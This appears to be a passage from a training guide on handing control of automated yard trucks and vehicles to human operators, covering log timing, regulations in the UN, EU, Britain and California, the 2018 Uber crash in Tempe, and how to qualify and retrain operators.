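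The desk sends the message at 14:40:00 and gets the reply at 14:40:02, so the midpoint is 14:40:01. The truck's reply gives 14:39:59. The desk clock is therefore two seconds ahead of the truck's, and a message takes about one second each way. The investigator can now convert the time of any event from one clock to the other.

| Event | Truck clock | Desk clock |
|---|---|---|
| Operator presses the button to accept | 14:32:18 | 14:32:20 |
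| Truck registers the acceptance | 14:32:19 | 14:32:21 |
| Truck brakes for the worker, and the desk screen shows that the operator has the steering | 14:32:20 | 14:32:22 |
| Operator reads the screen and starts to steer | 14:32:21 | 14:32:23 |
| First steering command reaches the truck | 14:32:22 | 14:32:24 |

Two of the four seconds come from the clocks, one from the network and one from the operator reading the screen before steering. Both accounts are accurate, but the log records when the software assigned the steering to the operator, while the operator reported when they began to steer.

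The comparison also shows a design fault. For three seconds, from 14:32:19 to 14:32:22, the operator was officially in control of the steering, but no command from the wheel had reached the truck. Training could shorten this by a second at most, because network delay accounts for the other two. The manufacturer should design the truck to stand still after a transfer until the first command arrives.

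The calculation can be off by up to half the round-trip time, which is one second here. For example, if the test message took 1.5 seconds to reach the truck and the reply took 0.5, the estimated lead would be half a second too small. Clocks also drift, so the investigator should run the test soon after the event. If some of the difference remains unexplained, the investigator should note it and leave both original entries as they are. Setting every truck and desk from the same time server would prevent most such disputes.

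### What UN Regulation 157 requires

UN Regulation 157, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), requires a recorder in cars and lorries with an automated lane keeping system, which can steer and control speed for long periods. In the version that added automatic lane changes, the recorder logs each time the system goes on or off and each time it issues a takeover request (which the regulation calls a transition demand). It also logs events such as emergency manoeuvres, automatic stops, serious failures and detected collisions.

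Many entries must give a reason from a fixed list. The system may have switched off because the driver used the switch, turned the wheel, or pressed a pedal while holding the wheel. A takeover request may follow a planned event, an unplanned event, a system failure, or a driver being unavailable, absent or unbuckled. Each entry has a date and a time to the second, accurate to within one second, so two vehicles could record the same collision up to two seconds apart. Within one vehicle, the records must show the order of events even if several have the same time.

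The recorder would provide much of the yard's record, but its required entries don't show what the driver noticed or which hazards were still unresolved. An investigator could learn that a driver turned the wheel nine seconds after a request, but not whether the driver had looked in the mirror first.

Investigators also have to retrieve the data in time, because new entries replace the oldest once the memory is full. The regulation sets no minimum or maximum capacity, although a note in the text mentions a proposal for 2,500 timestamps, or about six months of use. Manufacturers must protect the data against tampering and make sure it can still be read after a crash of a set severity. National law governs who may see it.

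The UN working party on automated vehicles agreed that the recorder's main purpose is to monitor safety and show when the system was in control, according to meeting notes on GlobalAutoRegs. Others may use the data to settle liability, but the working party did not design the requirements mainly for that. IGARR's *United Nations new regulation for emergency lane keeping system* (2025) reports later UN guidance on recorders for vehicles with higher levels of automation, and describes the recorders as a way to clarify whether the driver or the system was responsible. Operators should assume that people will use the data both to monitor safety and to settle liability.

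### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts wider duties on companies that make or use AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their life. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, by understanding its limits, guarding against relying on it too readily, overriding it and stopping it. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the developer, to keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

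The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the organisation that uses the system its own duties. The organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk as defined in the Act, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Employers must tell affected workers before using such a system at work.

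An organisation must also be able to show that it does these things. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* argues that good evidence of oversight would identify a named person, their authority to decide, the event that makes them step in, and whom they call next. It would also include a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. An organisation chart, the paper argues, does not prove oversight. Many companies have a log-retention policy but cannot show that it covers the system in question or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

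These high-risk duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. According to National Law Review, the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

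Article 26 may never apply directly to the driving software of a yard truck. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, the same amendment moved machinery into the group of products governed by sector laws, which takes it out of the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems. Road vehicles were already in that group. However, the Act's list of high-risk uses in employment includes software that allocates tasks based on a worker's individual behaviour. Software that estimates an operator's workload from their behaviour and reassigns tasks accordingly might qualify, but no court has ruled on this.

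### The user-in-charge in Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separates driving from legal responsibility more explicitly. A *user-in-charge* is a person in the vehicle who could drive it but is not driving while an authorised self-driving feature is on. A guide for transport managers on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, explains that an authorised company, rather than this person, is generally responsible for how the vehicle drives itself. The user-in-charge still has other duties and must respond when the system asks them to take over.

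The Act withdraws this protection from someone who has not taken control by the end of the transition period, the time the system allows for the takeover. A lorry could then be stopping itself while the person in the seat, who has not touched the controls, is legally responsible as its driver. A trainee who has learned only that "the company is responsible in automatic mode" would be wrong about who is responsible while the lorry stops.

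If such a person ignores a request and a crash follows, Mondaq expects investigators to reconstruct events second by second. They would ask when the request came, whether the system communicated it properly, when the transition period ended, what the person was doing, and whether that person had trained for such requests or missed any before. The guide also advises operators to preserve the software version, sensor condition, earlier faults and the decisions that put the vehicle on the road. A record of the takeover alone won't show, for example, that a manager sent the vehicle out with mud over its sensor.

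For journeys with no user-in-charge, the Act provides for licensed operators to oversee the vehicles. Their exact duties await further regulations.

### California's choice of what to report

A company can record every transfer, but a regulator has to choose which ones companies must report. Companies testing automated vehicles in California used to file annual reports of *disengagements*, in which a person or the system switched the automation off. The state ended these reports with new rules on 28 April 2026.

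The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) gives the weak link between disengagements and safety as the main reason. Test drivers often take over for routine or precautionary reasons, when nothing is wrong with the system. Vehicle companies made this argument during the consultation, and the department accepted it.

A company testing with a driver in the seat must now file a monthly report of any case in which the driver took over because of a system failure. A system failure is a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. The report gives the date, time, location and cause of each case, in language a non-technical reader can understand. Companies have 120 days after the rules take effect to set up their reporting.

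For vehicles without a driver, companies report *immobilizations*, in which a vehicle stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) lists the details they must give, including how long the vehicle was stopped, what people tried before moving it by hand, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle.

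The old measure was poor, partly because its scope was unclear. The California DMV describes it as covering any deactivation, including precautionary ones. The California Assembly Transportation Committee defines it more narrowly, as covering only failures of the technology and cases in which safety required someone to switch the technology off. Companies that read the definition differently would have produced numbers that nobody could compare.

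The new measure loses some information, though. A test driver who brakes because the car seems not to have detected a cyclist can't know whether the car had detected the cyclist. The company has to decide afterwards whether the takeover followed a system failure, and if it decides that it didn't, the case is left out of the monthly report. Such cases may be the most useful for finding a fault before it hurts someone.

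However, counting every takeover against a company gives it a reason to discourage takeovers, and its drivers may then wait too long to take over. A yard can avoid both problems by recording every transfer for its own use and reporting only failures and harm to outsiders. It should never rank operators by how seldom they take over.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test automated driving killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator, was alone in the car. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives a second-by-second account.

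The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, and did not predict that she would cross the car's path. It identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait a second before acting, to avoid braking for false alarms, and had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. Vasquez switched the automation off by taking the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact.

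A record of only the mode at impact would therefore have shown a human driver. The same could happen when a system shuts itself down. The California Assembly Transportation Committee describes a 2021 crash in which a Pony.ai test vehicle hit a sign within 2.5 seconds after its automation switched off. A record has to cover the time before the last transfer. UN Regulation 157 provides for this by linking entries from the 30 seconds before a crash to the vehicle's crash data.

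Vasquez had been streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB found that she looked down repeatedly during the trip and looked back at the road about a second before the impact. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the force of the collision. Her defence said she had only been listening to the show.

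The NTSB also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency. Some months earlier, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but managers seldom checked the video. The NTSB listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk as further factors.

The criminal case dealt only with the operator. In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

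### Does the operator absorb the blame?

Vasquez was in the position that Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone." Her paper *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples to protect the people inside. When a complex system fails, blame falls on the nearest person, even one who had little control over what it did. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

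Elish bases the argument on accidents and the public accounts of them, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. People attributed both largely to human error, although the operators had been working with confusing information from automated systems. These well-known cases show how blame can shift to operators, but not how often it does.

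The first argument for personal duties is that they protect the public. Herzberg had no say in the test and no protection except the software and the person in the seat. If no specific person had a duty to watch the road, a company could put someone in the seat just for appearances. The California DMV gives test drivers such duties, requiring them to monitor the road, the vehicle and the automated system, and to be able to take over immediately. Clear duties can also protect operators. A British user-in-charge knows when someone else is responsible for the driving, but there was no such period for Vasquez.

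Both arguments are persuasive in the Tempe case. Vasquez could see the road and had a working brake pedal, so she was not blamed for something beyond her control. But Uber gave one person the job of watching a mostly reliable machine for long periods, and the vigilance experiments Bainbridge cited in 1983 suggest people cannot sustain that attention. Uber also did little to check whether its operators were watching. The NTSB faulted both Vasquez and Uber, but only Vasquez was held criminally responsible.

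A duty is fair if the operator has the information, time and authority to carry it out. The operator of truck 3 had all three when answering the call, but could not have steered away from the worker between 14:32:19 and 14:32:22. If the yard's rules make the operator solely responsible for those three seconds, they create the kind of crumple zone Elish describes. An employer can apply the same test to each duty in the transfer table and assign any that fail to the manufacturer or a manager.

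### Getting people to write honest records

Operators who expect punishment for every mistake will write "no problems". Under the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A yard could similarly promise not to discipline anyone for an honest mistake reported before the end of the shift. The promise should exclude deliberate falsification and conduct such as watching a television show while supervising a truck.

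The yard has to tell operators that this promise does not bind a prosecutor or an injured person's lawyer, either of whom may obtain the records. Operators should also know before they start what the logs and cameras record, who can see the data and how long the yard keeps it.

Trainees can practise with the four-second disagreement. The instructor sets the desk clock two seconds fast without telling anyone, runs a transfer, and asks the trainee to write an account of it before seeing the log. The trainee then compares the two and explains the difference in a separate, dated note. The account comes first because people who see the log first tend to fit their memory to it, and the investigator then loses an independent account. The instructor should give credit for "I don't know" and for mistakes that trainees report against themselves, and mark down an account that matches the log only because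 the trainee changed it.

Managers need to write entries too. For truck 3, they would record how many trucks the operator had, whether a colleague was available, and whether anyone had already reported pallets in that lane. Mondaq warns that fleets may come to treat repeated warnings as normal, for example when a vehicle keeps switching its automation off in the same place. One operator sees only the latest case, so someone else with the authority to take the truck out of service has to look for the pattern.

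Managers can check whether operators are reporting takeovers by comparing their entries with the machine log. If the log records 40 takeovers in a week and operators have written entries for 25, the manager should find out whether the form takes too long or people are afraid to fill it in. Managers should ask the same question when the number of reported mistakes suddenly falls, before treating the fall as an improvement.

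Companies also have to give outsiders the whole record. In October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The car stopped, then dragged her 20 feet. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, the state withdrew Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused the video of the crash before it showed the dragging. Cruise never regained its permit to run cars without a driver. Operators who see their employer withhold part of a record will have little reason to write a full account themselves.

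## Qualifying operators and keeping them current

Transfer records show how operators behaved in the situations they met. Before letting someone work alone, an employer must also judge how they would handle situations they have not met, and must repeat that judgement later because people forget and software changes. *Qualifying* an operator means deciding that they may do particular tasks without supervision, and the operator is *current* for as long as that decision holds.

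### What to measure

No single test covers the whole job. Each of the measures below leaves something out, so an assessor needs several of them.

| Measure | What the assessor does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Mode questions | Asks which mode a truck is in, who brakes for people and what the truck will do next | Whether the operator would have acted on the answer |
| Scored transfers | Times each step of a takeover and checks the operator's description of the scene | Whether the operator should have taken over at all |
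| Reliance scores | Counts wrong manoeuvres accepted and right ones vetoed | How the operator decides when errors are as rare as they are at work |
| Simultaneous requests | Runs several calls at once and records how long the most urgent one waited | How alert the operator is after two quiet hours |
| Audit of transfer records | Compares a sample of the operator's entries with the machine's log | Situations that never arose, or that the operator avoided |

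An assessor can ask questions about the system's mode while the simulation is paused or running. Pausing it and blanking the screens shows what operators already know, but not how long they would take to find out. Asking over the radio during the run shows how long they take, but it adds to their work and lets them read the answer off the screen. Reading the screen is a good habit in the yard, so the assessor should use questions during the run to test whether operators can find the mode quickly, and questions during pauses to test whether they hold a wrong belief that would stop them looking.

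Most questions should come shortly after a transition, especially one that the truck started or refused. If questions come at random moments and the trucks spend 80% of their time in independent autonomy (the yard figures in this section are invented), a trainee who always answers "independent" will score about 80%.

Audits have the advantage of covering real work, but an operator who lets every difficult truck stop and then waits for a colleague to deal with it will have a clean record. The auditor should compare operators who work similar shifts and look for transitions that one of them rarely makes.

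The yard should set a minimum for each measure, because an average would let fast takeovers make up for poor mode awareness. However, a competent operator with a 95% chance of passing each of five independent tests has only a 77% chance of passing them all. Allowing one retest helps that operator, but it also helps a weak one, whose chance of passing a given test rises from 50% to 75%. Retests should at least use new scenarios.

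### What a clean run of drills can prove

The learning objective for taking over truck 3 asked for success in 20 varied runs out of 20. Suppose a trainee's true chance of failing a drill is *p*, and that the drills are independent. The chance of *n* drills without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

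*upper bound* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a trainee passes all 20 takeover drills, the 95% upper confidence bound on their failure rate is 13.9%. A trainee who fails that often, or about one takeover in seven, would still pass all 20 drills one time in 20.

| Drills without a failure | Failure rate that remains possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

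A trainee needs to complete 59 drills without a failure to show a failure rate below 5%. If they fail one of the 59, the upper bound on the rate rises to about 7.8%, and they would need 93 drills in total, with no other failures, to bring it back below 5%.

A failure rate of 5% may still be too high. At 12 calls an hour, an operator gets 96 calls in an eight-hour shift and would fail nearly five of them. Most real calls are easier than the test drills, so the actual number should be lower, but the test can't show how much lower.

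Requiring operators to pass more drills without a failure also rejects more good ones. A yard that allows no failures in 59 drills will turn away about 45% of operators whose true failure rate is 1%, unless it quietly starts to excuse failures.

The yard's requirements should depend on the consequences of a failure. If the operator is late and truck 3 stops by itself in a side lane, 20 drills may be enough. If the failure could hurt someone, no practical number of drills is enough and the truck needs a safeguard. For example, the software can ignore the steering wheel until the camera picture is live, so operators don't have to prove that they would always wait for it.

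### Pooling results and varying the scenarios

If 12 trainees each complete 20 drills without a failure, the yard has 240 clean drills and an upper bound of about 1.2% on the group's average failure rate. That can help to judge the course or the design of the transition, but it can't certify any one trainee. One of the 12 might fail one drill in ten while the others never fail, and that person would still have a 12% chance of completing 20 drills without a failure.

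Even the average is less certain than it looks, because results from the same person tend to resemble each other. A common correction divides the number of drills by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

where *m* is the number of drills per trainee and *r* is the correlation between two results from the same trainee. If *r* is 0.2, the 240 drills count as only 50 and the bound rises to 5.8%. Clean results can't reveal *r*, so the yard would have to estimate it from earlier groups in which some people failed.

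Repeating a scenario has a similar effect. Twenty takeovers around the same pallet in the same lane are closer to one test than to 20. But varying the drills across mode changes leaves few for each. The yard permits eight changes between driving modes, so dividing 59 drills equally would give each change about seven. After seven clean drills, the failure rate for that change could still be as high as 35%. It makes more sense to concentrate the drills on the three rare but dangerous changes, and to vary the place, the weather, the obstacle and the deadline within each.

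Trainees also tell each other about the scenarios, so a trainee can pass by remembering that the pedestrian appears behind the trailer at dock 4. Instructors may also start teaching to the test, often without meaning to, particularly if the yard judges them by their pass rates. The yard can reserve a fifth of its scenarios for assessment only. If trainees do much better on the scenarios in general use than on the reserved ones, they have probably memorized the scenarios rather than learned the job. Someone other than the instructor should assess each trainee.

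### The consortium's practices

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) is an industry programme that publishes voluntary practices for companies developing self-driving vehicles. AVSC (2019) sets out how to select, train and supervise the test drivers who sit in these vehicles and take over when the automation fails.

Applicants need three years' driving experience and must pass a driving test, a drug test and a check for serious driving offences and crimes. The company also interviews them about their attitude. It should look for people who are interested in new technology but "not naively confident" in it, and who expect the vehicle to fail. This attitude suits a prototype, but an operator who always expected failure would probably veto too many correct manoeuvres in a yard with mature trucks.

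The training has gates between its stages:

1. Trainees learn manual and defensive driving in a classroom and on a closed course. They have to pass a written exam and a driving test before going further.
2. In the classroom, they learn about the sensors, the limits of the automation, and how to recognize whether it is on.
3. Back on the closed course, they watch the vehicle handle scripted scenes whose outcome the instructor knows. The instructor then adds situations beyond its abilities, introduces faults, and runs it in a degraded state.
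4. After another written test and closed-course assessment, they drive on public roads under supervision, sometimes starting as an observer or as the second crew member.

AVSC rules out deliberate faults on public roads. It allows simulators for dangerous scenarios but warns that they can't reproduce the feel of driving. Trainees see normal behaviour before failures, as in the drills suggested earlier for the yard. AVSC based the practice on its member companies' experience and existing guidance, and reports no trial of the sequence.

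After qualification, drivers take periodic refreshers and written tests on the current hardware and software. Remedial training is separate and follows an infraction, a poor performance review, a long absence or a loss of skill. The practice gives no interval for "periodically" and sets no pass marks.

On 25 August 2026, the consortium published a practice for remote assistants. According to the announcement (AVSC, 2026), it covers common terms for training and qualification, baseline topics, evaluation after training, recurrent and remedial training, ways of measuring performance, interface design, and the operator's well-being. The announcement itself gives no retraining intervals or pass marks.

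### California's requirements

The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the binding rules that the state adopted in April 2026, has separate sections for test drivers, remote drivers and remote assistants. The table compares these rules with the consortium's 2019 practice.

| | Consortium: test driver | California: test driver | California: remote driver | California: remote assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
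| Entry | Three years' driving experience, no serious violations in the last three years, driving test, interviews, drug test, criminal record check | Licence held for three years, at most one violation point, no at-fault crash with injury or death, no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years | The same driving record, and any licence endorsement the vehicle requires | A valid driving licence |
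| Topics | Manual and defensive driving, sensors, limits, screen, crew communication, attention | The system's capabilities and limits, defensive driving, recovery from hazards | The automated system, how to escalate a problem, and the remote driving tools | The automated system, how to escalate a problem, and the remote assistance tools |
| Progression | Classroom, closed course, supervised public roads | Instruction that suits the driver's experience and the maturity of the system | Foundation training, then training for each type of task | Foundation training, then training for each type of request |
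| Evaluation | Written and practical tests between stages | The manufacturer certifies that the driver has completed its course | Assessment and certification for each type of task | Assessment and certification for each type of request |
| Retraining | Periodic refreshers, and remedial training after set events | No interval | No interval | No interval |

Test drivers and remote drivers also need a permit from the state. The manufacturer must immediately remove anyone who stops meeting the requirements, and may reinstate that person only after checking that they qualify again. Remote drivers of heavy trucks must meet further rules on commercial licences, working hours and drug testing.

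Certifying operators by task is the most useful idea here for a system whose autonomy changes. The manufacturer must be able to show at any time which remote tasks or requests each person may handle. A yard could likewise certify operators for particular transitions, so that a new operator could answer calls and approve routes before qualifying to steer a moving truck. The software could then send each call to someone qualified to handle it.

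Under the rules, the manufacturer writes the course, sets the assessment and certifies the result. These sections specify no pass mark or minimum number of hours, so two companies could certify people of very different ability, even though the department can review the training. A company applying to test without a driver must describe how it trains its remote staff, and companies must report material changes to a course within ten business days.

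The sections on test drivers and remote drivers match the California DMV's January 2026 draft apart from minor wording, so a course designer who had worked from the draft would have little to change for those roles. In its statement of reasons, the DMV describes its last edits, such as adding revision dates to forms, as non-substantive. A larger change came earlier, since the original proposal would have required a permit for remote assistants as well as remote drivers, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

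A new California law will require remote drivers to be in the United States and to hold a licence valid in California for the class of vehicle they drive. It was enacted on 30 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2028, according to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026). An earlier version, summarized by the California State Assembly, also covered remote assistants and the technicians who attend incidents, and would have required California licences. The final law leaves companies free to employ remote assistants abroad.

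Unlike a remote driver, a remote assistant needs no permit or clean driving record and may work in another country. These looser requirements are easier to defend if the vehicle checks the assistant's advice before acting on it. If an assistant's suggested path can lead a truck into danger, the assistant needs much of a driver's judgement. The yard operator does both jobs from the same desk, so it makes sense to apply the stricter requirements for remote drivers.

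### A comparison with airline operations staff

Airlines employ ground staff who plan and monitor flights and help decide whether they should continue. Like remote assistants, these staff influence a vehicle without steering it. Halldale's *EASA Puts Operational Control Competence in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) proposals for training them.

EASA does not license these staff, whereas the United States authorizes its flight dispatchers. Under the proposals, each airline would identify everyone who performs such a function, whatever their job title, and define their tasks and their authority to decide. The staff would complete initial and refresher training and demonstrate their knowledge and competence. EASA reasons that vague roles lead to overlapping responsibilities, and that training that is not based on their actual tasks may leave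 people unable to assess the risk of a flight.

EASA's proposed rules and California's rules both base training on the operator's task. EASA's would also require refresher training, while California's sections on test drivers and remote staff require an initial course and then continued eligibility. EASA's proposal would give airlines a transition period to revise their courses.

### How skill and knowledge fade

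A refresher interval should depend on how fast people lose what they learned. Neither Bainbridge, who argued that manual skill fades, nor the NTSB, in its report on the Asiana crash, measured how skill changes from month to month. AVSC uses refreshers to give drivers practice in skills they rarely need on public roads.

Knowledge can fade within weeks, as it did for the drivers in Beggiato and Krems's cruise control experiment, so a yard shouldn't assume that operators will remember a written warning about wet docks from one season to the next. Ordinary work may not refresh that knowledge, since rare events still troubled the experienced pilots Sarter and Woods studied.

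These findings suggest that truck operators will keep the skills they use daily and lose the ones they seldom use, but they don't show how soon. The yard can measure this, preferably together with other sites that use the same trucks. Suppose 18 operators finish the course. The trainer assigns them at random to three groups of six and tests one group after one month, one after three months and one after six. Each operator takes the test only once, because taking it would refresh the skill. If the slowest operators still meet the standard after three months but not after six, a refresher every three months is a reasonable start. Groups of six can show only a large decline, so the yard should repeat the exercise with later classes. It should do this only where a safeguard covers the failure, and give everyone practice straight after the test.

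It is better to schedule refresher drills from the machine log than by a fixed date, because the log records when each operator last made each transition. An operator who took the wheel of a moving truck last week may not need that drill, while a colleague who last did so in March does. Only successful transfers should count, and the yard must never let operators create dangerous transitions to stay current. They can practise those in the simulator.

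### When to retrain

| Trigger | What the yard does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Tests the transitions that the log shows the operator has not made recently, and retrains where needed | Everyone repeats the whole course and stops paying attention |
| Long absence | Supervises the first shifts and checks knowledge of the current software | The operator remembers the old version very well |
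| Software change | Suspends certification for the affected transitions until the operator has practised the new behaviour | The manufacturer reports new features but not changed behaviour |
| Incident | Reviews the log and the entries first, then retrains if the operator lacked knowledge or skill | Retraining covers up a bad design or an impossible workload |
| Run of poor records | Finds the step that is going wrong and practises that | Chance variation looks like a loss of skill |

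Certifying operators separately for each transition keeps most of this retraining short. When an update removes the veto prompt for empty docks, operators need to requalify for supervised autonomy, but they can keep answering calls in the meantime.

After an incident, the yard should ask whether a well-trained operator could have done better with the same information and time. If not, retraining that operator will not help. It may also discourage others from reporting, since people soon see retraining as punishment if it follows every honest report.

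The manager needs a threshold for poor records that allows for chance. Suppose operators take 100 calls a week and normally answer 2% of them late. If five late answers trigger retraining, an ordinary operator will reach that number by chance in about 5% of weeks. With ten operators, the yard will retrain someone needlessly about every two weeks. A threshold of seven cuts this to about once in six months, but an operator whose true rate has doubled to 4% will reach it in only about one week in nine. It is better to look at several weeks together and to check whether the operator worked more night shifts.

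### Testing the programme itself

Operators can pass a course's tests without getting better at the job. AVSC recommends reviewing the course at least once a year, covering how trainees react to it, what they learn, how they behave afterwards and what results follow. Trainees' reactions are the easiest of these to collect but probably the least informative, because people may enjoy a lesson that does not change what they do.

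Comparing scores before and after a course is also weak evidence, because practice alone improves scores, as it did in the five-run robot experiment by Chiou and colleagues. Improvement after a bad week is weak evidence for a different reason. An operator who normally has two late answers a week and happens to have seven will most likely have about two the following week, whether or not the yard retrains them. A manager who sends everyone with a bad week on a course will therefore see most of them improve and may credit the course.

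A comparison group deals with both problems. To test a new lesson on wet docks, the yard could randomly assign half its operators to take it in March and the other half in June. In May, everyone would take the same test on scenarios that neither group has seen, with an assessor who doesn't know who has had the lesson. The June group should spend the same amount of time on ordinary simulator practice in March, so that any difference in scores isn't just due to extra simulator time. Everyone eventually gets the lesson, which makes this arrangement easier to accept than withholding the lesson from one group.

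The difficulty is finding enough trainees. Suppose trainees currently miss 40% of wrong dockings, and the yard hopes the new lesson will halve this. If each person makes a single decision, the yard needs about 80 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Having each person make many decisions reduces the number of people needed, but not in proportion, because one person's results are related. A continuous measure, such as the time a trainee takes to describe the scene correctly, also needs fewer people. About 17 in each group would be enough to detect a difference of one standard deviation, which is a large effect.

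Most yards don't have that many operators, but the manufacturer has access to them across its customers and could run the comparison once for everybody. A single yard can still introduce the lesson on one shift before another and compare the two, although the shifts may differ in traffic and operator experience.

The yard should then check whether the result carries over to work. Collisions are too rare to show a difference between two small groups, but the logs contain thousands of ordinary decisions. The manager can compare how often operators in each group opened the camera view before wet dockings and in dry lanes, where no check was necessary. If the group that took the lesson opened it more often before wet dockings but not in dry lanes, that would suggest the lesson had taught them when to look.
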